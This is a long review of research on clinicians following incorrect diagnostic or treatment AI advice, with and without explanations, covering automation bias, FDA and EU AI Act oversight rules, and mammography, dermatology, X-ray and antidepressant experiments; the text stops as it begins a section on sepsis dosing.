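# Clinicians misled by incorrect AI diagnoses that come with explanations

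## Why clinicians were given explanations along with AI diagnoses

Diagnostic AI is software that takes in a patient's scans, test results or medical history and proposes a diagnosis. Usually, a clinician weighs the proposal against what they see in the image or the patient, then makes the decision.

AI advice can help clinicians detect disease. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects physicians' diagnoses, describes a Swedish trial in which AI support raised the number of breast cancers found by screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. In a colonoscopy trial, AI support raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. But physicians who use an accurate model do not always become as accurate as the model. In a third trial in the review, physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76%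 on diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%.

Those physicians gained little from a model that could outscore them. Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and follow a model when it is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and neglect evidence against it, was familiar in aviation long before it became a concern in radiology. Along with human oversight, the remedy people propose most often is to give the clinician an explanation, meaning anything shown with an AI diagnosis to indicate why the system gave it. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, still recommends explanations that "demand evaluation rather than passive acceptance". Proponents hope that clinicians who can see the grounds for a diagnosis will notice when those grounds are bad.

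### Kinds of explanation

A heat map colours the regions of an image that most influenced the model's output. Grad-CAM, a common method, works backwards from the score for a diagnosis to find the parts of the image that raised it. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used another method to make heat maps for PulmoFoundation, their model for reading slides of lung tissue. On slides from high-risk patients, the maps highlighted solid tumour growth and dead tissue, which pathologists already associate with a poor outlook.

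An explanation can be a marked region, such as a box around a nodule on a chest X-ray. When the input is a table of numbers, a system can show a feature list. For example, a program that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, might list a fast heart rate and a high lactate level as the two values that contributed most to the alarm. Another system might show similar cases, such as three earlier photographs of moles that resemble the patient's, each with its biopsy result. A system can also give written reasons, usually from a language model, such as "The patient has crushing chest pain and a raised troponin level, so a heart attack is likely."

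Explanations differ considerably in what a clinician can check. A box on an X-ray only marks a location. Written reasons contain statements about the patient and about medicine that a clinician can check against the chart or a textbook. They also read like a colleague's argument, which may be an advantage or a danger.

### The argument in four steps

For an explanation to save a clinician from a wrong AI diagnosis, four things have to happen.

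1. The clinician reads the explanation.
2. The explanation reveals the error.
3. The clinician recognises the error.
4. The clinician then reaches the right answer.

Explanations were meant to help clinicians catch a model's mistakes. Suppose a model labels a harmless mole as melanoma because the photograph contains a ruler, and in its training photographs doctors had mostly placed rulers beside moles that worried them. A heat map highlights the ruler. A dermatologist sees that the ruler has nothing to do with cancer, disregards the label, examines the mole and calls it harmless.

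An explanation may fail to help a clinician catch a wrong diagnosis. A dermatologist with a full waiting room may read the label and skip the heat map. The map may also fail to reveal the error. If the model misjudged the colour of a mole, the map highlights the mole, exactly as it would for a correct diagnosis. Gitau has a related worry about confidence. A model may give one cell type 52% and another 48%, but many systems display only the winner, and a picture of the influential regions doesn't show how close the two were. Written reasons are even less reliable for revealing errors, since a language model can write a plausible justification for a false diagnosis.

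The third step fails when the dermatologist sees the coloured ruler and assumes the model was detecting the edge of the mole. The fourth step is easy to forget. Learning that a model had a bad reason for its diagnosis removes a ground for believing it, but does not supply another diagnosis, and the mole might still be a melanoma.

An explanation helps correct a wrong diagnosis only if all four steps succeed, so their chances multiply. If each step had an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, explanations would lead clinicians to correct about two in five wrong diagnoses (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41). That would be worthwhile if explanations did no harm, but an explanation that fails to reveal an error can make the error more convincing. A clinician who has some doubt about a diagnosis given alone may stop doubting it when it comes with a plausible reason. The net effect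 is the number of errors corrected minus the number of extra mistakes, and finding it requires measurement. A trial that reports only final accuracy can't show which step failed.

### How regulators took up the argument

The idea entered United States law in December 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act. The act excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from device regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if it met four criteria. Under the fourth, the software must be intended to let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

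The FDA published its interpretation of the criteria as final guidance in September 2022. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* summarised the guidance's reasoning that high automation and time pressure may make professionals more susceptible to automation bias. The FDA replaced this guidance on 6 January 2026 and re-issued the replacement on 29 January, according to the slides from its March webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). The fourth criterion still applies because it is in the statute.

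The current FDA guidance, which is nonbinding, describes what a reviewable basis involves. Developers should state the software's purpose and the inputs it needs, and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm and on what data. For the individual patient, the output should include relevant information and anything unknown, such as missing or unexpected values. The agency wants the most useful information first, to avoid overload. It distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the software did not prompt them. It also holds that urgency worsens automation bias and that software for time-critical decisions therefore cannot meet the fourth criterion.

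Two features of the FDA's guidance matter for the experiments on misleading explanations. First, software that analyses a medical image remains a regulated device even if it explains its output, so providing heat maps for radiologists never exempts it. A basis that clinicians can review can help to exempt software that works from symptoms, laboratory values and history, for which written reasons are best suited. Second, the FDA now intends not to enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the remaining criteria. A clinician shown only one diagnosis has no listed alternatives to compare it with, so more depends on whether reviewing the basis exposes a mistake.

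The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets out its human oversight rules in Article 14 (current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page). Providers of high-risk systems must enable the people overseeing them to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias (the article's own term), interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. The article lists interpretation tools as an example of what may help, but it does not specifically require heat maps or written reasons.

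The Act's oversight duty, in Article 14, does not yet bind the makers of medical AI. Under the original timetable, all of the Act's rules would have applied by August 2027. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, took effect on 27 July 2026, and the high-risk duties for AI in medical devices now start on 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The oversight duty may also change, because a new paragraph, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, allows limits on several articles, including Article 14, where product-safety law already gives equivalent or higher protection.

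A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, objects that the Act makes providers responsible for awareness of the bias but does not adequately address two of its causes, the design of the system and the context of its use. American developers must intend that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation, and European providers must enable correct interpretation of the system's output, but neither rule by itself requires evidence that clinicians catch wrong diagnoses. The FDA only notes that some developers may need to run usability tests. Both regulators in effect assume that the third and fourth steps of the argument hold. A 2023 trial in JAMA tested that assumption with biased models and heat maps.

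### Measuring whether a clinician was misled

Counting how often clinicians agree with an incorrect AI diagnosis overestimates how often the AI misled them, because clinicians often make the same mistakes on their own.

Guo and colleagues tested the model PulmoFoundation in a trial with eight pathologists at Nanfang Hospital in Guangzhou. The pathologists diagnosed 658 cases twice, four weeks apart, once with the model's diagnosis on the screen and once without it. Half of the pathologists had the AI in the first round and half in the second. They saw only a label, with no heat map or indication of the model's confidence. Overall, they were right in 91.7% of readings with the label and 83.2% without it.

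The AI's label was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings. In 93 of those (77.5%), the final diagnosis matched the wrong label, and Guo and colleagues write that the pathologists "adopted the erroneous label". But most of the 93 were cases that the same pathologist also got wrong without the AI, so the percentage probably overstates how often the label misled them.

| Final diagnosis when the AI's label was wrong | Readings |
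|---|---|
| Matched the label; the pathologist was also wrong without AI | 81 |
| Matched the label; the pathologist was right without AI | 12 |
| Correct | 26 |
| Wrong, but different from the label | 1 |
| Total | 120 |

Three of the trial's four tasks allowed only two answers, such as benign or malignant. On these tasks, if a pathologist and the AI both misdiagnose a case, their answers must match, even if the AI's label didn't influence the pathologist.

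Two other measures are better. One is wrong-advice accuracy, the share of correct final diagnoses among cases in which the AI was wrong, here 26 of 120, or 21.7%. This figure means little without a comparison. The table implies that without AI the pathologists were right in at most 39 of the same 120 readings, about a third, compared with 83.2% over all the cases. The model's errors were therefore mostly on slides that the pathologists also misdiagnosed on their own.

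The trial had 32 harmful switches, in which a pathologist changed a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one after seeing the AI's advice. In 12 of them the pathologist ended on the wrong label that the AI had shown, and only those 12 suggest that the AI misled anyone. They make up 0.2% of all assisted readings, which is roughly the figure a hospital would want before buying the system. They also make up 10% of the readings in which the AI's label was wrong, and at least 31% of the readings in which the label was wrong and the pathologist had the right answer without it. The 31% figure is the relevant one for anyone who relies on pathologists to resist the AI's mistakes.

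The other 20 harmful switches are probably noise, since people who read the same slide twice sometimes change their minds. In these cases the pathologist was right without the AI and wrong with it, but had not adopted a wrong label, and in at least 19 of the 20 the label was correct. Carry-over between the rounds could also have hidden some harmful switches. A pathologist who saw a wrong label in the first round might have remembered it a month later and repeated the error without the AI, which would make it look like an error the pathologist would have made anyway. Guo and colleagues tested for carry-over and found no significant sign of it.

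The trial also gives a reason not to treat all deference (following the AI's advice whether or not it is correct) as a fault. PulmoFoundation's label was correct in 97.7% of readings, so a pathologist who always copied it would have done better than the group, which was correct in 91.7%. The pathologists rejected a correct label about 340 times, more than three times as often as they followed a wrong one. An explanation that only made them warier of all the AI's labels could have caused more wrong diagnoses than it prevented.

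PulmoFoundation's mistakes were natural errors, meaning that a working model made them. Such errors are realistic but scarce. All eight pathologists read every case, so the 120 readings come from only 15 cases, which is weak evidence of how people respond to bad advice. Many experimenters therefore use planted errors, which are wrong recommendations that they choose or build themselves. They can plant as many as they need for their statistical analysis, and can put them on cases that clinicians would normally get right, so that a wrong final answer is better evidence of the advice's effect.

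Deliberately planting wrong AI diagnoses in a study can distort its results. Clinicians who see a wrong diagnosis every third or fourth case may become more suspicious than users of a model with a 2% error rate would, and errors written by hand may be easier or harder to spot than those a real product would make. Because no ethics committee would let researchers give false diagnoses to a doctor who is treating a patient, most of this research is also limited to vignette studies, in which clinicians judge written or illustrated cases.

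## Wrong AI advice without an explanation, 2004 to 2024

To judge what an explanation adds to a wrong diagnosis, researchers need to know how often the wrong diagnosis misleads clinicians on its own. The earliest measurements come from breast screening, where clinics used computer-aided detection (CAD) long before modern AI. CAD software marks areas of a mammogram that may contain a cancer. These marks, called prompts, come without an explanation. The film reader, who may be a radiologist, a radiographer or a breast clinician, examines the marked area and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

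### Missing and misplaced prompts on mammograms

A British trial of one CAD program, R2 ImageChecker, found that prompts made no significant difference to the share of cancers that readers caught or the share of healthy women they recalled. But the trial included only about 16 cancers that the software had missed, too few to show how readers respond to its mistakes. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) used a set of 60 cases, chosen to include as many of the software's naturally occurring errors as possible. Of the 30 cancers in the set, the software had marked the right place in 10, only wrong places in 11, and nothing in 9.

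Twenty readers from the trial judged the new cases with prompts and recalled 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% in the trial. To find out whether the new cases were harder, the team gave the same films without prompts to 19 other readers, who recalled 68%. The gap between the groups was widest for cancers that the software had left unmarked.

| Type of case | Correct decisions with prompts | Correct decisions without prompts |
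|---|---|---|
| Cancer, right place marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, only wrong places marked | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, some marks | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks | 94% | 88% |

Some of these cancers were probably impossible to see. Six senior readers reviewed the films again, knowing where each cancer was, and the team excluded six cancers as undetectable based on their judgments. For the remaining unmarked cancers, readers with prompts were right 33% of the time, compared with 54% for readers without them.

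The team thought of the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so it could not assign readers at random, which weakens the comparison. Readers with prompts also did somewhat worse on the cancers that the software had marked correctly and recalled fewer healthy women, so they may just have been less inclined to recall anyone. The nine-point difference on correctly marked cancers was not statistically significant, and even if it accurately reflects how the groups differed, it accounts for only about a third of the 25-point gap on unmarked ones.

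Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways in which a missing prompt could cause a missed cancer. A reader may search an unmarked film less thoroughly, or may notice a doubtful spot and decide it is harmless because the software has not marked it. The manufacturer designed the software to help readers find abnormalities, not to help classify them, as in the second case.

In a newer eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader caught 71% without AI and 39% with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers looked at those cases less often and for less time when the AI had flagged nothing. This is consistent with a less thorough search, but a reader who had already dismissed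 a spot as harmless would also look away sooner.

It was understandable that the readers relaxed when they saw an unmarked film. In the case sets of the original trial, between about 8% and 25% of unmarked films contained a cancer. In the new set a third did, and nobody had told the readers. Only ten of the twenty readers returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four of those ten thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, although its miss rate had roughly doubled to two-thirds. Five found the prompts more useful than in the trial because fewer seemed distracting.

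The same group later reanalysed the original trial, in which 50 readers had judged 180 mammograms both with and without prompts. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) suspected that the prompts had helped some readers and hindered others, even though they had no effect on average. They measured the difficulty of each of the 60 cancers by the share of readers who had missed it without prompts, and each reader's skill by the share of cancers recalled minus the share of healthy women recalled. They then used regression to estimate how much the prompts changed the chance of a correct recall for every combination of skill and difficulty.

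Prompts helped the 44 less skilled readers catch more of the 45 easier cancers, a rise of 1.6 percentage points from about 90%. But prompts made the six most skilled readers miss more of the 15 hardest cancers, and the share they caught fell by 14.5 points, from about 40% to about 26%. The software had correctly marked only 4 of those 15.

The finding about the best readers is fragile. The researchers drew the lines between skilled and less skilled readers, and between easy and hard cancers, after looking at the data. They also identified the six readers by their good results without prompts, and people chosen for a good result tend to do worse the next time anyway. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because readers' skill scores were not significantly related to the share of cancers they caught, but the relation came close to significance (p = 0.08). They also found no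 significant effect when they analyzed cancers with wrong prompts separately. The reanalysis is better evidence that prompts can harm some readers even when the average shows no significant effect than that they harm experts in particular.

Another mammography study found an effect in the same direction as the 2004 experiment, but smaller. Patient Care, a trade publication, reported that doctors found 37.4% of the cancers the software did not mark when they worked without it, and 30.1% when they used it. For cancers the software did mark, using it made almost no difference (82.7% and 83.1%).

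### Faulty advice about skin disease

Newer systems propose a diagnosis, rather than directing attention to a place as a CAD prompt does. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, trained a neural network to sort images of pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses, including melanoma. In an online test, 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists, diagnosed each image first alone and then with the network's help. When that help was a probability for each of the seven diagnoses, their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%.

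Two other kinds of help produced no gain: a single probability that the lesion was malignant, and a set of similar images with known diagnoses, which is a form of explanation. Participants took an average of 16.5 seconds to answer with the similar images and 4.6 seconds with the seven probabilities, and they enlarged fewer of the similar images as the test went on.

The team then tested the most successful format, the seven probabilities, with deliberate errors. In some cases where the network had ranked the correct diagnosis first, the researchers switched the numbers so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked first instead. The 155 participants saw a few of these altered outputs among genuine ones. The median participant's accuracy rose by 9.5% with genuine probabilities and fell by 6.3% with altered ones. Groups at every level of experience were susceptible, including people who had examined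 skin lesions with a dermatoscope (a magnifying instrument with its own light) for more than ten years.

This is strong evidence of harm, because each participant had answered without help moments earlier and the loss comes from answers they then changed. A working model might do more harm, because its mistakes usually bear some resemblance to the truth, while a random wrong diagnosis is sometimes absurd.

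The experiment also casts doubt on the common proposal to show clinicians how confident the system is. Tschandl and colleagues found that people gave up their own diagnosis more readily when the network gave its top diagnosis a much higher probability than theirs. After the switch, the high probability was attached to a wrong diagnosis. A displayed probability can alert a clinician to a close call, but a high probability for a wrong diagnosis adds to the pressure to agree. Tschandl and colleagues concluded that the trust people need to benefit from good advice also exposes them to bad advice, and left open whether explanations would reduce the risk.

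Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, found far less harm. They recruited 389 board-certified dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians, along with other doctors, to diagnose photographs of inflamed skin. For each photograph, a physician listed up to three possible diseases in order of likelihood. The computer then suggested one disease without an explanation, and the physician could put it first, add it to the list or ignore it.

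The researchers randomly assigned physicians to one of two models. The weaker was a real neural network that was correct 47% of the time. The researchers created the stronger one by replacing 65% of that network's mistakes with the right answer, which raised its accuracy to 84%. The instructions mentioned that the model was not perfectly accurate but did not state how accurate it was.

On the eight main diseases in the experiment, even the weaker model raised the share of dermatologists whose leading diagnosis was correct from 27% to 36%, and the share of primary care physicians from 13% to 22%. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell by only 1.2 percentage points in both groups, which could easily be due to chance. Physicians made a harmful switch in fewer than 2% of the cases with a wrong suggestion.

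That percentage should be read as carefully as the 0.2% in the trial of lung pathologists, because these photographs were hard and most physicians had no correct diagnosis to abandon. If dermatologists were right on about 27% of the photographs that the model got wrong, a 2% rate of harmful switches would mean that they abandoned about 7% of their correct diagnoses. For primary care physicians, if they were right on about 13%, the figure would be about 15%. These are rough upper limits, and they would be higher if physicians also found the photographs that the model got wrong unusually hard. Still, they are well below what most other experiments found. Physicians were more likely to accept a wrong suggestion when their own diagnoses were all wrong. Dermatologists then made it their leading diagnosis 10% of the time, and primary care physicians did so 14% of the time.

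A likely reason these physicians resisted wrong advice is that Groh and colleagues revealed the correct disease after every photograph, which let them learn how good their model was. They seem to have learned this, because on photographs where both models made the same suggestion, dermatologists revised their list 40% of the time with the weaker model and 47% with the stronger one. Doctors seldom get such prompt feedback in a clinic. The physicians had also committed to an answer before seeing the suggestion, but that alone doesn't explain their resistance, since the people misled by Tschandl's altered probabilities had done the same.

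In this experiment, moving the "Update my top prediction" button from the top of the three options to the bottom made physicians choose it nine percentage points less often. It also lowered dermatologists' final accuracy by 12 points, more than a wrong suggestion did.

### Planted errors on chest X-rays and mammograms

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested whether doctors treat bad advice differently when they believe it comes from a machine. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients online from an X-ray, a short clinical history and a piece of advice. The advice was correct for six patients and wrong for two.

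Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some doctors were told that it came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. The descriptions were otherwise the same, including the claim that the source's record was on a par with experts in the field. Each doctor received wrong advice on two randomly chosen cases, so the difficulty of particular X-rays does not explain the results.

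Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when it carried the AI label, while the other physicians' ratings did not differ significantly. The rating combined how much they agreed with the findings, how useful they found them, how much they trusted the source and whether they would consult it again. The label had no significant effect on either group's diagnoses. Radiologists who expressed a lower opinion of the AI followed its mistakes about as often as they followed Dr. Johnson's. A hospital that surveys its doctors about their trust in a new system may therefore learn little about how they will use it.

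| Response to the two cases with wrong advice | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the wrong advice both times | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Rejected it once | 44.2% | 41.0% |
| Rejected it both times | 28.3% | 17.3% |

These percentages imply that radiologists were about 50% accurate when the advice was wrong, and the other physicians about 38%. Both figures are upper bounds, because Gaube and colleagues counted any disagreement with wrong advice as a correct diagnosis, even if the doctor's alternative was also wrong. Both groups were about 40 percentage points more accurate on cases with correct advice. That difference combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice, and the two cannot be separated because no group worked without advice.

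Doctors were less confident in their diagnoses when these were wrong, so many may have doubted the advice but accepted it anyway. The wrong advice was particularly likely to mislead doctors on two X-rays with abnormalities in places they are known to overlook, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. A doctor who doesn't think to check those places won't see the evidence that a plausible diagnosis is wrong.

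The advice in this experiment also included something close to a written explanation. Each diagnosis came with a description of what the X-ray supposedly showed, and for the wrong diagnoses the researchers chose plausible findings that would support the conclusion if a doctor accepted them. Since every doctor received the findings, the experiment cannot show whether they made the wrong diagnoses more persuasive.

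The most widely cited figures on automation bias in radiology come from Dratsch, Chen and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), which tested advice given without an explanation. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Next to each mammogram they saw a grade that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had chosen the grades themselves, making the first ten correct to establish the system's credibility and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

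| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was correct | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

HealthDay (2023) reported that inexperienced radiologists were also significantly more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high, which would mean needless tests for healthy women. Experience helped, but the most experienced group was still wrong on more than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion. How much experience helps may depend on the task. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms swayed inexperienced readers but not very experienced ones.

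The experiment shows that radiologists' grades closely followed the suggestions, whether they were right or wrong. It is too strong to treat the drop from 79.7% to 19.8% as the harm that wrong advice did, as people often do, because the higher figure comes from mammograms with a correct suggestion on the screen. Radiologists working alone might have agreed with the official grade less often. Choosing between neighbouring grades is also a matter of judgment, so a suggestion can move a radiologist from one to the next without hiding anything obvious on the image.

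Five radiology societies cited the result in a joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, where they questioned whether a human reader and an AI tool will catch each other's errors. In a news item from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggested several remedies, including showing the probability of each output and teaching users how the system reasons.

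### Records, boxes and missed lung cancers

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had the same radiologists read the same images with and without advice, a comparison missing from Gaube and Dratsch. Six radiologists looked at 90 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with lung cancer, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They did this four times, at least a month apart, the first time without AI. In the other three sessions, they saw the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" in the corner of the image, and the experimenter read the result aloud.

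There was no AI in those sessions either. One of the researchers had chosen all the results and made 12 of them wrong, labeling four cancer cases normal and eight healthy patients abnormal. The wrong results were the same in each session. In one session the radiologists were told that the AI result would be kept in the patient's file, and in another that it would not. In the last session they were told it would be kept, and a box on the X-ray outlined the suspicious region whenever the result was "Abnormal". The analysis covers five radiologists, because the sixth had not fully believed the cover story.

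| Session | Cancers missed when the AI result was wrongly "Normal" | Needless scans ordered when it was wrongly "Abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept on file, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept on file, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The radiologists hardly ever missed these four cancers without AI, but they missed a third of them when a wrong "Normal" was on the screen and kept on file. The order of the sessions cannot explain the increase in misses, because familiarity with the images should have made later sessions more accurate. Of the radiology experiments, this one shows most clearly that wrong advice can turn a correct decision into an incorrect one.

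The differences between the three AI sessions are less certain. Keeping the result on file led to more needless scans than deleting it (p = 0.03), and perhaps to more missed cancers (p = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues think radiologists are less willing to contradict an AI when the disagreement will be recorded, since agreeing looks safer if a lawyer later reads the file. That is plausible, and worrying if true, because hospitals have good reasons to keep such records. But five radiologists reading eight images make only 40 decisions per session, so the effect on needless scans amounts to about two decisions.

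The box is a simple explanation, and radiologists missed fewer cancers in the session with boxes (20.7% against 33.0%, p = 0.04). The boxes could not have exposed the AI's errors on these cancers, because a box appeared only with an "Abnormal" result and the missed cancers were all labeled "Normal". A box could have exposed a false "Abnormal" result by outlining healthy lung, but the number of needless scans did not fall significantly (p = 0.19). The researchers suggest that boxes saved the radiologists effort on some images and left them more attention for the rest. The improvement may also have come from practice, because the session with boxes always came last.

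### Error rates, sham systems and real patients

These experiments cannot show how often wrong advice misleads clinicians in ordinary work, because the advice was wrong far too often. It was wrong in 12 of 40 test cases in Dratsch's study, two of eight in Gaube's and 12 of 90 in Bernstein's, whereas PulmoFoundation, the lung pathology model, was wrong in about 2% of readings. Frequent errors may put people on their guard, but most participants had good reason to expect better advice, so it was sensible for them to follow it. Dratsch's radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, Gaube's doctors had read that the source matched the experts, and Alberdi's readers remembered a more reliable program.

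Hospitals sometimes rely on a system that is much worse than they think. Sánchez recounts the case of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. The experiments in which the AI made many errors are a better guide to situations like this than to the use of a well-tested product.

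Sham systems also make different mistakes from real ones. R2 ImageChecker and PulmoFoundation tended to fail on cases that clinicians also found hard, whereas Bernstein's four planted misses were on cancers that radiologists almost always caught. Such planted errors show that advice can override sound judgments, but a real product would probably override fewer of them.

The biggest difference from clinical practice is that no patient's health depended on the answers. The doctors in Gaube's study took a 10-to-15-minute web survey, with a raffle as the reward, and some would surely look harder at a real patient's X-ray. Real work also brings fatigue, time pressure and fear of litigation, which could make it more tempting to agree with the AI.

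The best evidence from practice is the Swedish screening trial, in which AI support raised the number of cancers found. If radiologists had often missed cancers because the AI had missed them, more women should have developed symptoms before their next screening. Sánchez reports that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women were found between screenings in the group with AI support, and 1.76 per 1,000 in the group without it. Across all the women in the programme, there was no sign that misplaced trust in the AI outweighed its benefits. But this is an average, like the one in the British trial of R2 ImageChecker, and it does not show what happened to the women whose cancers the AI missed.

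## Explanations attached to wrong treatment advice, from 2021

Some of the first experiments to vary the explanation attached to wrong advice were about treatment, where software recommends a drug or a dose. Wrong treatment advice is usually harder to identify than a wrong diagnosis. A biopsy can show whether a mole was a melanoma, but nobody finds out how a patient would have done on a drug they never took. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, point out that the best treatment is often hard to identify because the evidence is thin or experts disagree. The researchers in these studies therefore had to decide which advice to count as wrong, and each team decided differently.

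### Choosing an antidepressant

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each patient had already tried a drug that failed and had a medical reason to avoid certain others.

Five specialists in psychiatric drugs rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as the best choice (1), a fair choice (0.5) or the worst choice (0). The most common rating became the drug's score. A wrong recommendation was a drug that scored 0, such as venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure. A clinician's accuracy was the average score of the drugs they chose, so an accuracy of 0.357 does not mean 35.7% of the choices were right.

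Each clinician saw five cases without advice and 12 with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was wrong in four of the 12. The screen showed a top recommendation and four alternatives. According to a preliminary report on the experiment, Jacobs, Perlis and colleagues' *Integrating AI Recommendations into the Pharmacologic Management of Major Depressive Disorder* (2019), only the top recommendation was ever wrong. The researchers attributed each recommendation to a different model so that clinicians would not form a view of how reliable "the AI" was.

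Some recommendations had no explanation. Others came with a feature list, which highlighted four items in the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction, or with prescribing rules written by two specialists, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. The rest had a placebo explanation, a statement that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. Because the placebo gave clinicians nothing to check, the researchers could separate the effect of seeing an explanation from the effect of its content.

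| Explanation shown with the advice | Accuracy with correct advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature list | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored 0.357 on average without advice. Wrong advice lowered the average to 0.299 across all four kinds of explanation. Correct advice raised it to 0.384, but that increase could be due to chance.

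People often cite this experiment as evidence that explanations made wrong advice more harmful. In *When is accuracy off-target?*, a letter to the journal that published the experiment, McCradden (2021) interpreted the result as showing that explanations might introduce new risks, and asked whether clinicians should see them at all. Jacobs, in the talk slides *User-Centered Design for Antidepressant Prediction Models*, summarised the result by saying that feature explanations "reduced accuracy".

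The evidence for this reading is the statistically significant drop from 0.357 to 0.262 (p = 0.004). But 0.357 is the score with no advice, so the drop combines the harm of the wrong advice with any harm from the feature list. The effect of the list should be measured against wrong advice without an explanation, which scored 0.298. That difference is 0.036, and the published confidence intervals imply a margin of error of about 0.07 either way. The feature list may have made the advice somewhat more harmful, or it may have made no difference.

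With wrong advice, scores averaged 0.300 across the three kinds of explanation, almost exactly the 0.298 with no explanation. The misunderstanding that the feature list did the damage probably arose because the list was the only condition that differed significantly from no advice. But a significant result for one condition and a non-significant one for another do not show that the two conditions differ. One could use the same faulty reasoning to claim that the prescribing rules undid half the harm of the wrong advice, since they raised the score from 0.298 to 0.327, a difference that is also well within chance.

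The data better support the paper's more modest conclusion that explanations are not enough to stop clinicians from relying on bad recommendations. None of the explanations clearly protected clinicians, but each clinician saw only one wrong recommendation with each kind of explanation, so the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm.

The experiment was also poorly suited to detecting any effect of explanations, including over-reliance, because these clinicians mostly ignored the advice. Those who knew nothing about machine learning chose a drug that matched the recommendation 34% of the time, and those who called themselves extremely familiar with it did so 5% of the time. Wrong advice did far more damage in the mammography and X-ray experiments.

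The scoring is also open to doubt, because a clinician who always picked a "fair" drug would have scored 0.5, yet the psychiatrists averaged 0.357 on their own. They may have chosen badly, or the panel of five academics from the northeastern United States may have been stricter than practising psychiatrists or preferred different drugs. McCradden also questions the idea of accuracy here, since a clinician is not mistaken to consider that a patient minds one side effect more than another or cannot afford the drug that experts prefer. These objections weaken the experiment as a measure of harm to patients, but it is still evidence of influence, because something in the wrong recommendations moved clinicians away from the drugs the panel preferred.

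### Doses in intensive care

A group at Imperial College London studied drug and fluid dosing in sepsis, where there is even less agreement about the right answer. Patients with sepsis often need intravenous fluids and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Too much or too little of either can kill, but the best doses for a particular patient are unknown. The group had built a system, the AI Clinician, that used the records of 17,083 patients to learn which doses tended to precede survival.

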